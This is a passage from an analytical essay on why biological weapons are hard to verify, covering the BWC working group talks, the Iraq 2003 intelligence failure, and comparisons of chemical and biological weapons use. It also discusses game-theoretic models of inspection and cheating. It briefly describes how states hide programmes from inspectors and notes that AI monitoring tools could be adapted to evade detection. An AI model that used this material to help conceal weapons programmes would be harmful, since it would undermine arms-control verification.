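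The vote shows how few governments believed Russia, but it did not establish any facts. Russia had offered no good evidence of a weapons programme. It also had not formally raised the matter until it invaded, and a country that thinks its neighbour is making germ weapons would usually do so sooner. Still, the Pentagon's role made the story easy to tell, and there was no inspectorate that could have visited the laboratories and cleared Ukraine. Russia is still pursuing the subject and wants BWC members to consider adding overseas military laboratories to their yearly declarations.

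### Why biology is harder to inspect than uranium

Nuclear inspectors can measure fissile material, which only a few kinds of plant can produce. If a country declares 100 kg of highly enriched uranium and inspectors find 70, they know something is wrong even if they don't know where the other 30 kg went.

Biological inspectors can't check for missing material as nuclear inspectors do. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory's stock today is a poor guide to what it could hold in a month. A government that could make a weapon on demand would not need a large stockpile that satellites or inspectors could find. The work also fits into ordinary buildings and uses the same equipment as making vaccines, medicines, beer and animal feed.

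The treaty's ban depends on purpose. Members may hold any microbe for protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of the analyst Richard Guthrie's daily bulletins on BWC meetings, calls this the "general purpose criterion". It keeps the ban up to date, because it covers microbes that nobody has discovered yet. But it also means that an inspector who finds anthrax in a freezer has to work out why it is there before calling it a violation.

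Defensive research makes detection harder, because scientists sometimes study a weapon in order to protect soldiers against it. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small plant from commercial equipment to see whether anyone would notice. American officials said that both projects were defensive and legal. They may well have been, but the United States had not declared them, and a Russian inspector who found either one would be unlikely to have accepted that explanation. Similarly, the State Department admits that it has difficulty telling some permitted research in Iran from prohibited work.

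### Why a good indicator gives mostly false alarms

When weapons sites are rare, even an accurate indicator can flag mostly innocent sites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 laboratories and factories in the world could be used for biological weapons, and that 20 of them are used for that purpose. Suppose also that an indicator, such as unexplained purchases, flags 95% of the weapons sites and 5% of the innocent ones. It will flag 19 of the 20 weapons sites, but also 499 of the 9,980 innocent ones, so more than 96% of the flagged sites will be innocent.

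Analysts can improve on this by requiring additional indicators. The table assumes that each one is as accurate as the first and that their errors are unrelated.

| Number of indicators a site must trip | Weapons sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flagged sites that are weapons sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| Two | 18 | 25 | 42% |
| Three | 17 | 1 | 93% |

Three mediocre sources of information can therefore be far more useful than one good one, even though they miss three weapons sites out of 20. But their errors are usually related. An innocent drug company that fears industrial spies may guard its buildings, hide its purchases and turn visitors away, so the second and third signs add very little to the first.

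### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly told Congress that Iraq had biological weapons and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. They seemed to have plenty of evidence, including several human sources, suspicious purchases and Iraq's long record of lying to inspectors.

Most of the evidence for an Iraqi biological weapons programme came from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany and said that Iraq was making germs in trucks. German intelligence would not let the CIA question him, but American analysts circulated about a hundred reports based on his story. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had already determined that one of the other sources who seemed to confirm the story was a fabricator, but its warning did not reach the people who needed it. Colin Powell, then Secretary of State,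 showed drawings of the trucks to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

UN inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November. They visited the site where Curveball said the trucks were loaded and found nothing to support his claim. They also could not account for all the material Iraq had owned before 1991, and the American government took this as a sign that Iraq still had it. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, warned the Council against assuming that unaccounted-for items existed. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

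American investigators searched Iraq afterwards and concluded that it had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s and abandoned the programme by 1996. Curveball later admitted that he had made up his story. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The agencies' error was understandable. They had underestimated Iraq before 1991, and Iraq had hidden a biological programme from inspectors for four years. That history led them to read every ambiguous sign as guilt. The State Department is more careful about China, saying only that it lacks the information to decide whether China destroyed its old weapons. Readers who treat this as evidence that China kept them would be repeating the agencies' error.

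The episode also counts in favour of inspections. In early 2003 the inspectors were closest to the truth because they could visit the buildings. They could not prove that Iraq had no weapons, but with more time they would probably have discredited more of the claims that it did.

### How the inspection protocol failed

BWC members have been trying to add inspections for most of the treaty's life. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite images to visits. They found that no single measure would be enough but some combinations could be useful, which is consistent with the table above. In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty.

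By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a text of about 200 pages. Under it, members would have had to declare their defensive programmes and certain kinds of laboratory. A new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations when a member asked it to.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes could save it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and that it would put American defensive research and companies' trade secrets at risk. The objection about cheats was reasonable, since visitors would have given notice and a government could have kept its secret work away from declared sites. But some of those weaknesses existed because American negotiators had wanted to limit the visits to protect the same companies and defence laboratories.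 Most of America's allies thought a weak protocol was better than none.

That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the treaty's review conference adjourned for a year because of the dispute. The mandate still formally exists, but the group has not met since 2001.

### The working group that began in 2023

In December 2022 BWC members agreed to discuss verification again and created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty. The group first met in March 2023. It covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and decides everything by consensus. Members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but SIPRI reports that procedural deadlock prevented it from adopting a final report.

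The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would recommend that members set up another group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". These could include compulsory declarations, visits, investigations of suspected violations and perhaps a new organisation. The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The Working Group is not negotiating inspections itself, but the draft encourages members to hold practice inspections with companies to find out what works.

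By February 2026 all members accepted that this second group should exist, but they disagreed about what it should do. The United States wanted it to cover only the ban on having biological weapons and the duty to destroy them. Other governments wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share biological technology for peaceful purposes. Members also argued over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures". Supporters said a verification system without legal force would not work.

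CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a difficult start to the August 2026 session. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, expected delegates to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks, but several refused. The United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Meyer told delegates, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody," and sent them home early.

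Delegates made more progress in small groups later in the week. They settled the whole section on yearly declarations and almost all of the section on verification, where borrowing words from the BWC's ban helped. By the end they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. That figure overstates how close they are to success, because all of the agreement is provisional. If the group does not adopt the whole report, no member has to stand by any part of it.

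The remaining disputes are old. Countries that import biological equipment want a way to challenge sanctions and refused export licences, while exporters want to keep the final say. Delegates also disagree about whether the bodies they are creating should need consensus for every decision, and how much power to give the members' annual meeting. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the talks in recent sessions. But in August only the United States held out against a compromise on choosing scientific experts, and it also opposed letting the cooperation fund take money from donors such as the European Union.

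Consensus is a strange way to design a system for catching cheats, because it gives a veto to the United States and to each of the four countries accused in the State Department's report.

The working group holds its last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. The following week, the members' annual meeting will set dates for the 2027 review conference. If the working group adopts its report, the conference will receive the proposals for a verification group, a scientific advisory body and a system for international cooperation. The October 2025 draft would also increase the treaty's permanent staff from four to seven. Meyer has suggested the conference might put some of this into effect at once, but a decision on inspections would probably have to wait until 2032.

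If the working group fails, its mandate expires and the conference will have no agreed recommendations to consider. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better, and he calls the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. Its members could improve the investigation of alleged attacks, but the protocol bans only use, so secret programmes would remain as hard to check as they are now.

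### Is partial verification worth having?

People who say that the BWC cannot be verified are right that no inspector could certify that a large country has no biological weapons programme. Arms control officials have traditionally asked instead whether inspections would reveal a serious violation in time to respond. Biological inspections would often fail that test too.

But inspections can also discourage cheating by making it riskier. Suppose that a modest system has only a one-in-ten chance each year of exposing a particular programme. Over 14 years, the time between the BWC's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection, the chance of exposure would be:

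1 − 0.9^14 ≈ 77%

This is probably too generous, because a government that fools inspectors one year may fool them the same way the next, as Iraq did at Al Hakam. But even an imperfect threat of inspection can change what a government does. The Soviet Politburo started to discuss destroying its biological stockpile when it merely expected chemical weapons inspectors.

A stronger objection is that weak inspections would give false reassurance. A government with a hidden programme could show inspectors its declared laboratories, get a clean report and use it to answer every later accusation. The Soviet Union would surely have tried this. The harm would depend largely on whether other governments treated such a report as proof of innocence or only as one piece of evidence. Intelligence agencies would keep looking for hidden sites anyway, and they could compare their findings with the compulsory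 declarations.

The commercial objection seems weaker. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, and they have accepted inspections under the CWC since 1997.

The most useful inspection system would probably combine routine visits with investigations of specific suspicions. Choosing sites for routine visits at random avoids some of the false alarm problem, because a visit doesn't imply an accusation. Routine visits would also give honest governments a record to cite when a country like Russia accuses them. Investigations would do more to catch cheats, but only if inspectors could follow up on what they learned, as they did with the suppliers' sales records in Iraq.

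In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Software could help search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for inconsistencies. But *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that hostile users could adapt the same algorithms to evade the monitoring. A system that screened every laboratory in the world would also produce many false alarms, and someone would still have to visit the laboratories to investigate them.

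## Why have chemical weapons been used more than biological ones?

Since 1945, governments have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. This challenges both the view that norms against use hold by themselves, because governments have carried out chemical attacks despite the norm, and the view that inspections make a norm hold, because the weapons without inspectors have been used less.

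### Chemical attacks since 1945

Iraq carried out the largest chemical attacks of the period during its war with Iran in the 1980s. It gassed Iranian troops for years, and in March 1988 it gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq. The Security Council said in 1986 that Iraq had used chemical weapons, but it imposed no penalty.

The table lists the main wartime attacks. The figures for Iraq and Khan Shaykhun are the usual estimates. The Ghouta figure comes from *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). The other figures for Syria come from Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, Arab News, and *Syria* (2026), a statement by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Syrian Network for Human Rights lists the six attacks that the OPCW attributes to the Syrian government. The Ukrainian claims come from *Investigation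 concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026).

| Attack | Who established responsibility | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq against Iranian forces, 1983–1988 | UN investigators. Iraq admitted it in 1988. | Tens of thousands of casualties |
| Iraq at Halabja, March 1988 | Survivors, captured documents and later an Iraqi court | About 3,200 to 5,000 dead |
| Syria at Ghouta, August 2013, before it joined the CWC | Western governments. UN inspectors confirmed the nerve agent but had no mandate to name the user. | About 1,400 dead |
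| Syria at Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | A joint UN and OPCW inquiry | About 90 dead |
| Syria, six other attacks, 2016–2018 | The OPCW | 43 named dead at Douma, 35 named injured at Kafr Zeita |
| Islamic State at Marea, Syria, September 2015 | The OPCW | 11 people with symptoms |
| Russia in Ukraine, since 2022 | Ukraine, with OPCW help, for one attack in September 2024 | Ukraine claims 14,000 incidents, with troops needing medical care in 3,000 |

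The OPCW's investigators name a culprit when they have "reasonable grounds", which is the usual standard for international inquiries but lower than a criminal court would require.

Russia's chemical attacks in Ukraine are much less deadly than Syria's, but far more frequent if Ukraine's count is roughly right. The CWC lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under attack cannot tell which gas it is and may respond with a worse one. Ukraine says that Russian troops use it to force soldiers out of trenches and buildings, where they are easier to kill. In 2024 two laboratories working for the OPCW found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench, according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. The OPCW does not normally investigate who used a chemical. Ukraine's report of November 2026 is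 the first to link the gas to the Russian military, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

The United States has also accused Russia of using a more dangerous choking agent, but the laboratories did not report finding it. Russia denies using banned chemicals and says Ukraine has used them. TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev’s chemical provocation against Russia* (2024) reports that Russia's Foreign Ministry accused OPCW staff of "underhand dealings".

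Governments have also used nerve agents against individuals. The United States holds North Korea responsible for the murder of Kim Jong-nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They survived, but the poison later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. In 2020 a similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

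Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands blame Russia for all three cases. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) reports that national laboratories found a frog toxin in samples from Navalny's body. The case against Russia is partly an inference, since the governments argue that it had the means, motive and opportunity. Russian officials dismissed the finding as "necro-propaganda", according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). Toxins from living things fall under both the CWC and the BWC. If the five governments are right, Russia has therefore used a biological weapon in the legal sense, though the victim died of poisoning, not disease.

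### What the inspectors achieved

The CWC's inspectors checked the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, and they visit private chemical plants. A member that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, although no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Neither the NPT nor the BWC gives outsiders as much access.

Inspectors have had more difficulty with hidden weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after it joined the CWC, but for a decade the OPCW could not confirm that its declaration was complete. Inspectors got the access they needed only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found a large undeclared cache, including rockets of the type that had hit Ghouta. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's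 Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Syria may not be the only member that failed to declare everything. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports the State Department's view that Russia has an undeclared chemical programme. Some old weapons also still have to be destroyed. Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China, according to the Chinese delegation quoted in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

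Partial disarmament probably still saved lives in Syria. No later attack killed nearly as many people as Ghouta, and most later attacks used chlorine, an industrial chemical that no treaty could eliminate because every country needs it. But the death tolls may also have been lower partly because Assad kept the attacks small to avoid provoking the United States.

### The biological record

Many governments have had biological weapons, but few have used them. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* lists eleven states that had offensive programmes in the twentieth century, with at least one active in most years. It also counts 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the BWC.

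Japan's attacks in China, before and during the Second World War, were by far the worst biological attacks. Frischknecht writes in *The History of Biological Warfare* that biological weapons killed several tens of thousands of people in the last century, mainly in these attacks. The norm against using them already existed, but Japan had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and China could not retaliate with biological weapons of its own.

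The most disputed case since 1945 is Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where an anthrax epidemic began in 1978 while the white minority government was fighting African guerrillas. *Reanalysis of the anthrax epidemic in Rhodesia, 1978–1984* (Wilson, Brediger and colleagues, 2016) cites records of 10,738 human cases and about 200 deaths, in a country that had previously had about six cases a year. The disease seemed to skip some districts, no neighbouring country reported it, and nearly all the victims were African farmers. A Rhodesian commander later said he had refused an order to spread anthrax because of the danger to his own men.

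Turner (2025) reviews this evidence in *The Rhodesian Anthrax Epidemic* and still concludes that the epidemic was most likely natural. Anthrax already existed in the region, and the war had wrecked veterinary services. Wilson and colleagues note that vaccination continued mainly on the commercial farms, most of them white-owned, which would help explain why those farms escaped the disease. Turner does think Rhodesian forces used cholera against guerrillas, but *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats all of Rhodesia's biological attacks as allegations.

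*What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015) summarises a review by Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, which found that many reported biological attacks never happened. The review also found that illicit use has been more common than many people realise, but with fairly limited effects.

Small groups carried out some of the best-documented attacks. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made about 750 people ill, none of whom died. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to spread disease and toxins but failed each time, as *Emerging and re-emerging infectious diseases* notes.

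In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI traced the anthrax to a flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher there, had sent the letters. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got the anthrax from a defensive programme. The BWC allows such programmes, so full compliance with the treaty would not have stopped him from getting it.

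### Explaining the difference

Gas takes effect in minutes, so a commander can time an attack to help his troops. Disease takes days and may miss the people he wants to stop. Iraq used gas to break up Iranian offensives, and it could not have timed a disease outbreak to do the same.

Two organisations tried both kinds of weapon, which allows a fairer comparison because each had the same scruples about both. By Turner's account, the Rhodesian programme had its greatest successes with a chemical poison. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, but its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people.

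Biological weapons can also harm the side that uses them. A Japanese prisoner of war told American interrogators that more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers had died in 1942 after entering an area their own side had contaminated. The Rhodesian commander's refusal is further evidence of this risk. But the risk varies by agent, since anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. Gas can also blow back on the troops who release it, so this risk is not unique to biological weapons.

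Fear of retaliation explains whom states attacked with chemical weapons better than it explains why they chose chemical weapons over biological ones. Ethiopians, Kurds and Syrian civilians had no chemical weapons to fire back, and Iran had few if any. In 1991 Iraq had both chemical and biological weapons ready but used neither against the American-led coalition, which could have retaliated with far greater force.

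In *Norms and Deterrence*, Tannenwald and Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical taboo, argue that the threat of retaliation does not fully explain why armies have held back from using gas. They list wars in which armies did not use it although the enemy could not have replied in kind, including Korea, Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The United States did not gas Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective.

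Price thinks the taboo on gas owes more to accident than to natural disgust at poison. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague banned shells that spread poison gas, which nobody had yet developed, and they agreed partly because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the armies' gas departments exaggerated the dangers of gas to win tariffs and budgets. This frightened the public so much that governments wanted a new ban, which diplomats could present as confirming an old rule.

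Germany argued in the First World War that gas was no crueller than guns, and an American senator made a similar case against the Geneva Protocol. In its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq instead hid its chemical attacks until the last year, then said that it supported the rule against chemical weapons but had a right to defend itself. Price and Tannenwald see this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. They also show that it protected some people less than others. Italy excused its use of gas in the 1930s by calling the Ethiopians uncivilised, and in 1988 Iraq's foreign minister told a European audience, "You are living on a civilized continent."

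This account explains why users of these weapons lie, but not why they choose chemical weapons over biological ones. People may find spreading disease deliberately even more repugnant than using poison. If so, that repugnance did not stop eleven governments from preparing to spread disease, although some of them may have been willing to own a weapon they would have been ashamed to use.

The difficulty of tracing an outbreak to an attacker should make biological weapons more tempting, so it cannot explain why governments use them less than chemical ones. It may explain why we know of fewer biological attacks. Gas victims fall ill together and investigators can often take samples, whereas researchers still disagree about whether the anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia more than 40 years ago was deliberate.

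Speed and control best explain why chemical weapons have been used more than biological ones. Armies that wanted results chose gas because it acted faster and was easier to control, and they used it where the victims could not retaliate. The norm is still needed to explain why many other armies could have gassed a helpless enemy but did not. But the norm has been easier to keep for biological weapons, since most commanders had little to gain by breaking it. If new technology made biological weapons faster or easier to control, their rare use so far would be a poor guide to the future.

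### Did weak responses to Syria damage the norm?

President Obama had called chemical weapons a "red line", but the United States did not attack Syria after Ghouta. Instead, it agreed with Russia that Syria would join the CWC and give up its chemical weapons. Syria went on using them, and American air strikes after Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018 did not remove Assad or his hidden stocks. Russia's veto ended the joint UN and OPCW inquiry in 2017. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions the common view that the norm survived intact, because the United States did not strike after Ghouta and prosecutions are unlikely.

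Russia had protected Syria in the Security Council and could see how lightly Syria was punished. In *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), FDD, a hawkish policy institute in Washington, presents Navalny's death as a result of such impunity. Britain told OPCW members in November 2026 that the norm against chemical weapons was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the CWC, citing Russia and allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

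On the other side, Price (2013) argued soon after the Ghouta attack that it was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in Syria denied using gas and governments condemned it. *The World's Red Line* (Price 2013) adds that the use of gas led the United States and others to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. The second point is stronger than the first, because even a government that feels no shame will deny an attack if admitting it might bring air strikes. Price was also writing before most of Syria's chemical attacks.

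OPCW members have since become stricter. In June 2018 they voted to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and OPCW (2026) records that its investigators began work a year later. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them only after Assad's fall. Kohanets's *Ukraine Elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026–2028* reports that Russia has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council. In November 2026, 34 countries (fewer than a fifth of the OPCW's 193 members) and the European Union called on Russia to stop using tear gas in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

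A weak response to chemical attacks does not have to ruin the norm against them. The response to Iraq in the 1980s was weaker than the response to Syria, yet governments later agreed the CWC, and 25 years passed before the next large attack. Syria's attacks seem to have weakened the fear of punishment more than the belief that using gas is wrong. No government openly defends using lethal gas, but one that has a veto in the UN Security Council, or an ally with one, can expect to survive the penalties if it is willing to lie.

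## Why is a limit on use easier to keep than a limit on acquisition?

Governments kept using chemical weapons even though other governments usually found out, so visibility alone does not make a limit on use hold. Nuclear use would be just as visible, yet no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945. A good explanation has to account for both records, and for why ten states built nuclear weapons but only one used them.

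### A simple condition

Suppose that a government keeps to a limit when breaking it would bring less than it would cost:

G < pS + M

G is what a government gains by breaking the limit. p is the chance that other governments catch the violation in time to respond, and S is the harm their response does to the violator. M is the moral and domestic harm the violator suffers even if no foreigner finds out. The values below are invented to illustrate the condition, and nobody has measured the real ones.

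| Decision | G | p | S | M | pS + M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 50 | 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 119 | Complies |
| Acquisition, weak detection | 50 | 0.3 | 60 | 10 | 28 | Cheats |
| Acquisition, better detection | 50 | 0.7 | 60 | 10 | 52 | Complies |

The gain is the same in every row, but S and M are lower for acquisition because a secret plant has not killed anyone and governments may disagree about its purpose. Detection matters most in this example. If other governments had only a 30% chance of tracing a nuclear attack, its expected cost would fall from 119 to 50, which is equal to the gain.

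Better detection is just enough to make the limit on acquisition hold. If S falls from 60 to 55, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The history of the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range land-based missiles, gives this argument some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 but did not leave it until 2019. But the United States has also bombed Iran, so a government planning to cheat would find S hard to predict.

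The condition treats S as fixed, but a state that finishes its weapon can use it to deter punishment, as North Korea has done. The condition also leaves out the chance that a government is punished even though it obeys. If that chance is f, a government that obeys can expect to lose fS on average, and the condition becomes G < (p − f)S + M. With p at 0.7, a 10% chance of mistaken punishment lowers the right-hand side from 52 to 46 (0.6 × 60 + 10), which makes cheating worthwhile again. Iraq was punished this way in 2003, when it was invaded years after giving up its weapons.

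G also rises when a rival arms, and falls when an ally offers protection or other governments reward restraint. The condition applies only once a limit exists, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that adversaries must be open to a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one.

### Clear lines

Both S and M depend on people agreeing about what counts as a violation, and some limits are easier to agree on than others. The economist Thomas Schelling explains why in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. He observes that countries at war can seldom negotiate detailed rules, so each has to guess which rule the other will follow, and they tend to settle on one that both can recognise without discussing it. "No gas" is such a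 rule, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, which each side would answer in its own favour.

The rule Schelling called "no nuclears" works the same way. Once an army is allowed to use a nuclear weapon on one especially good target, it will soon find another that is almost as good.

A limit can hold even if it makes little military sense. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb air bases in China. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips before flying on to their targets. By about 1960 the smallest nuclear weapons were weaker than the largest conventional bombs, but people still treated nuclear weapons as a separate category. When someone proposed in the 1970s to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground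 caverns, Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea unanimously, without feeling any need to argue. The plan would have threatened nobody, but it would have made nuclear explosions more ordinary.

Schelling thought that a line like this gets stronger with time. In September 1964, President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, and Schelling took him to mean that the nuclear powers had built up an investment that one explosion could destroy. If Schelling is right, M and S grow with every year of non-use.

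He admitted that nobody knows whether the tradition could have recovered from a breach. A nuclear attack in Korea might have horrified people so much that it strengthened the taboo, or it might have worked so well that other countries copied it. Gibbons and Lieber argue that the answer depends on whether people hold the norm for moral or strategic reasons. A country that refrains only to avoid setting a precedent has little reason to keep refraining once another country has set it.

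Acquiring a weapon crosses no line as clear as using one until very late in the process. A state can enrich uranium from 3.67% to 60% to 90%, and each step looks much like the one before. A test explosion is a clear line, but by then the state already has a weapon, and Israel has never openly conducted a test.

Negotiators can draw artificial lines, as they did in 2015 when they capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67%. Schelling thought an arbitrary line could work if it was on everybody's map, like a line of latitude. But an army crossing a line of latitude is easy to see, while only inspectors can tell that a centrifuge plant has enriched uranium past 3.67%.

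### Inspections that reveal too much

Other countries would learn of a nuclear attack without inspectors, but they usually need inspectors to enforce a ban on acquisition. A state that lets inspectors in may be taking a serious risk.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state often refuses to give inspectors unlimited access because they could learn how to attack it. Such access would remove the other side's fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why states don't agree to limit arms. Both sides should otherwise prefer an agreement, since it would leave them in the same relative position for less money than an arms race.

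In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, and with some of the letters changed, the first state keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]R ≥ λB − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, B is how much better off a newly armed state is than one that has been caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose. R is the reward for keeping the agreement, and τ is the chance of detection. The state loses R if its effort succeeds or if the other side detects it first.

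Suppose R is 20, B is 100 and k is 2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the other side needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If better engineers raise the state's chance of success to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 87.5%. Suppose also that inspections with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible only with the less skilled state.

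The model also implies that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. A hidden bomb changes the balance of power far more if nobody is supposed to have one.

Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq after the 1991 war. Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the security service that both guarded him and concealed weapons programmes. The United States was secretly trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not put Saddam at risk of being overthrown, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and a clean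 report might not have saved him.

Their evidence from between the world wars is more convincing. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Countries could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert commercial aircraft factories to military use, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were.

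Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. The 1987 INF treaty used a narrower system. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans could install a sensor that identified missiles of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others.

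The 2015 agreement with Iran made a similar compromise. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran would probably have rejected an agreement that covered the bases, because access to them would have helped the United States choose targets.

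According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make adversaries more willing to agree to limits. The model does not include this effect, because its two states never change governments.

### Which technologies allow inspection

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compared 24 military technologies on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. A treaty needs more inspection when distinguishability is low, and inspectors will see more secrets unrelated to the treaty if the technology is also highly integrated.

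| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970. Limits are easiest to agree. | Warships, aircraft, artillery. Treaties rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology. Treaties need intrusive inspections, but states can accept them. | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953. Attempts at limits mostly fail. |

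A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart. But nuclear plants are few, and they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any risk to West Germany's other defences.

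Biotechnology belongs to what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where inspectors would have to see a great deal and governments have a great deal to hide. They count the BWC as support for their theory because its verification is so poor. That is generous, because the theory predicts that states will fail to agree on such technology, and 189 states have joined the BWC. A small G explains the BWC better. Governments that saw little use in the weapons could accept a treaty without inspections, but the treaty did nothing to stop the Soviet government from making them.

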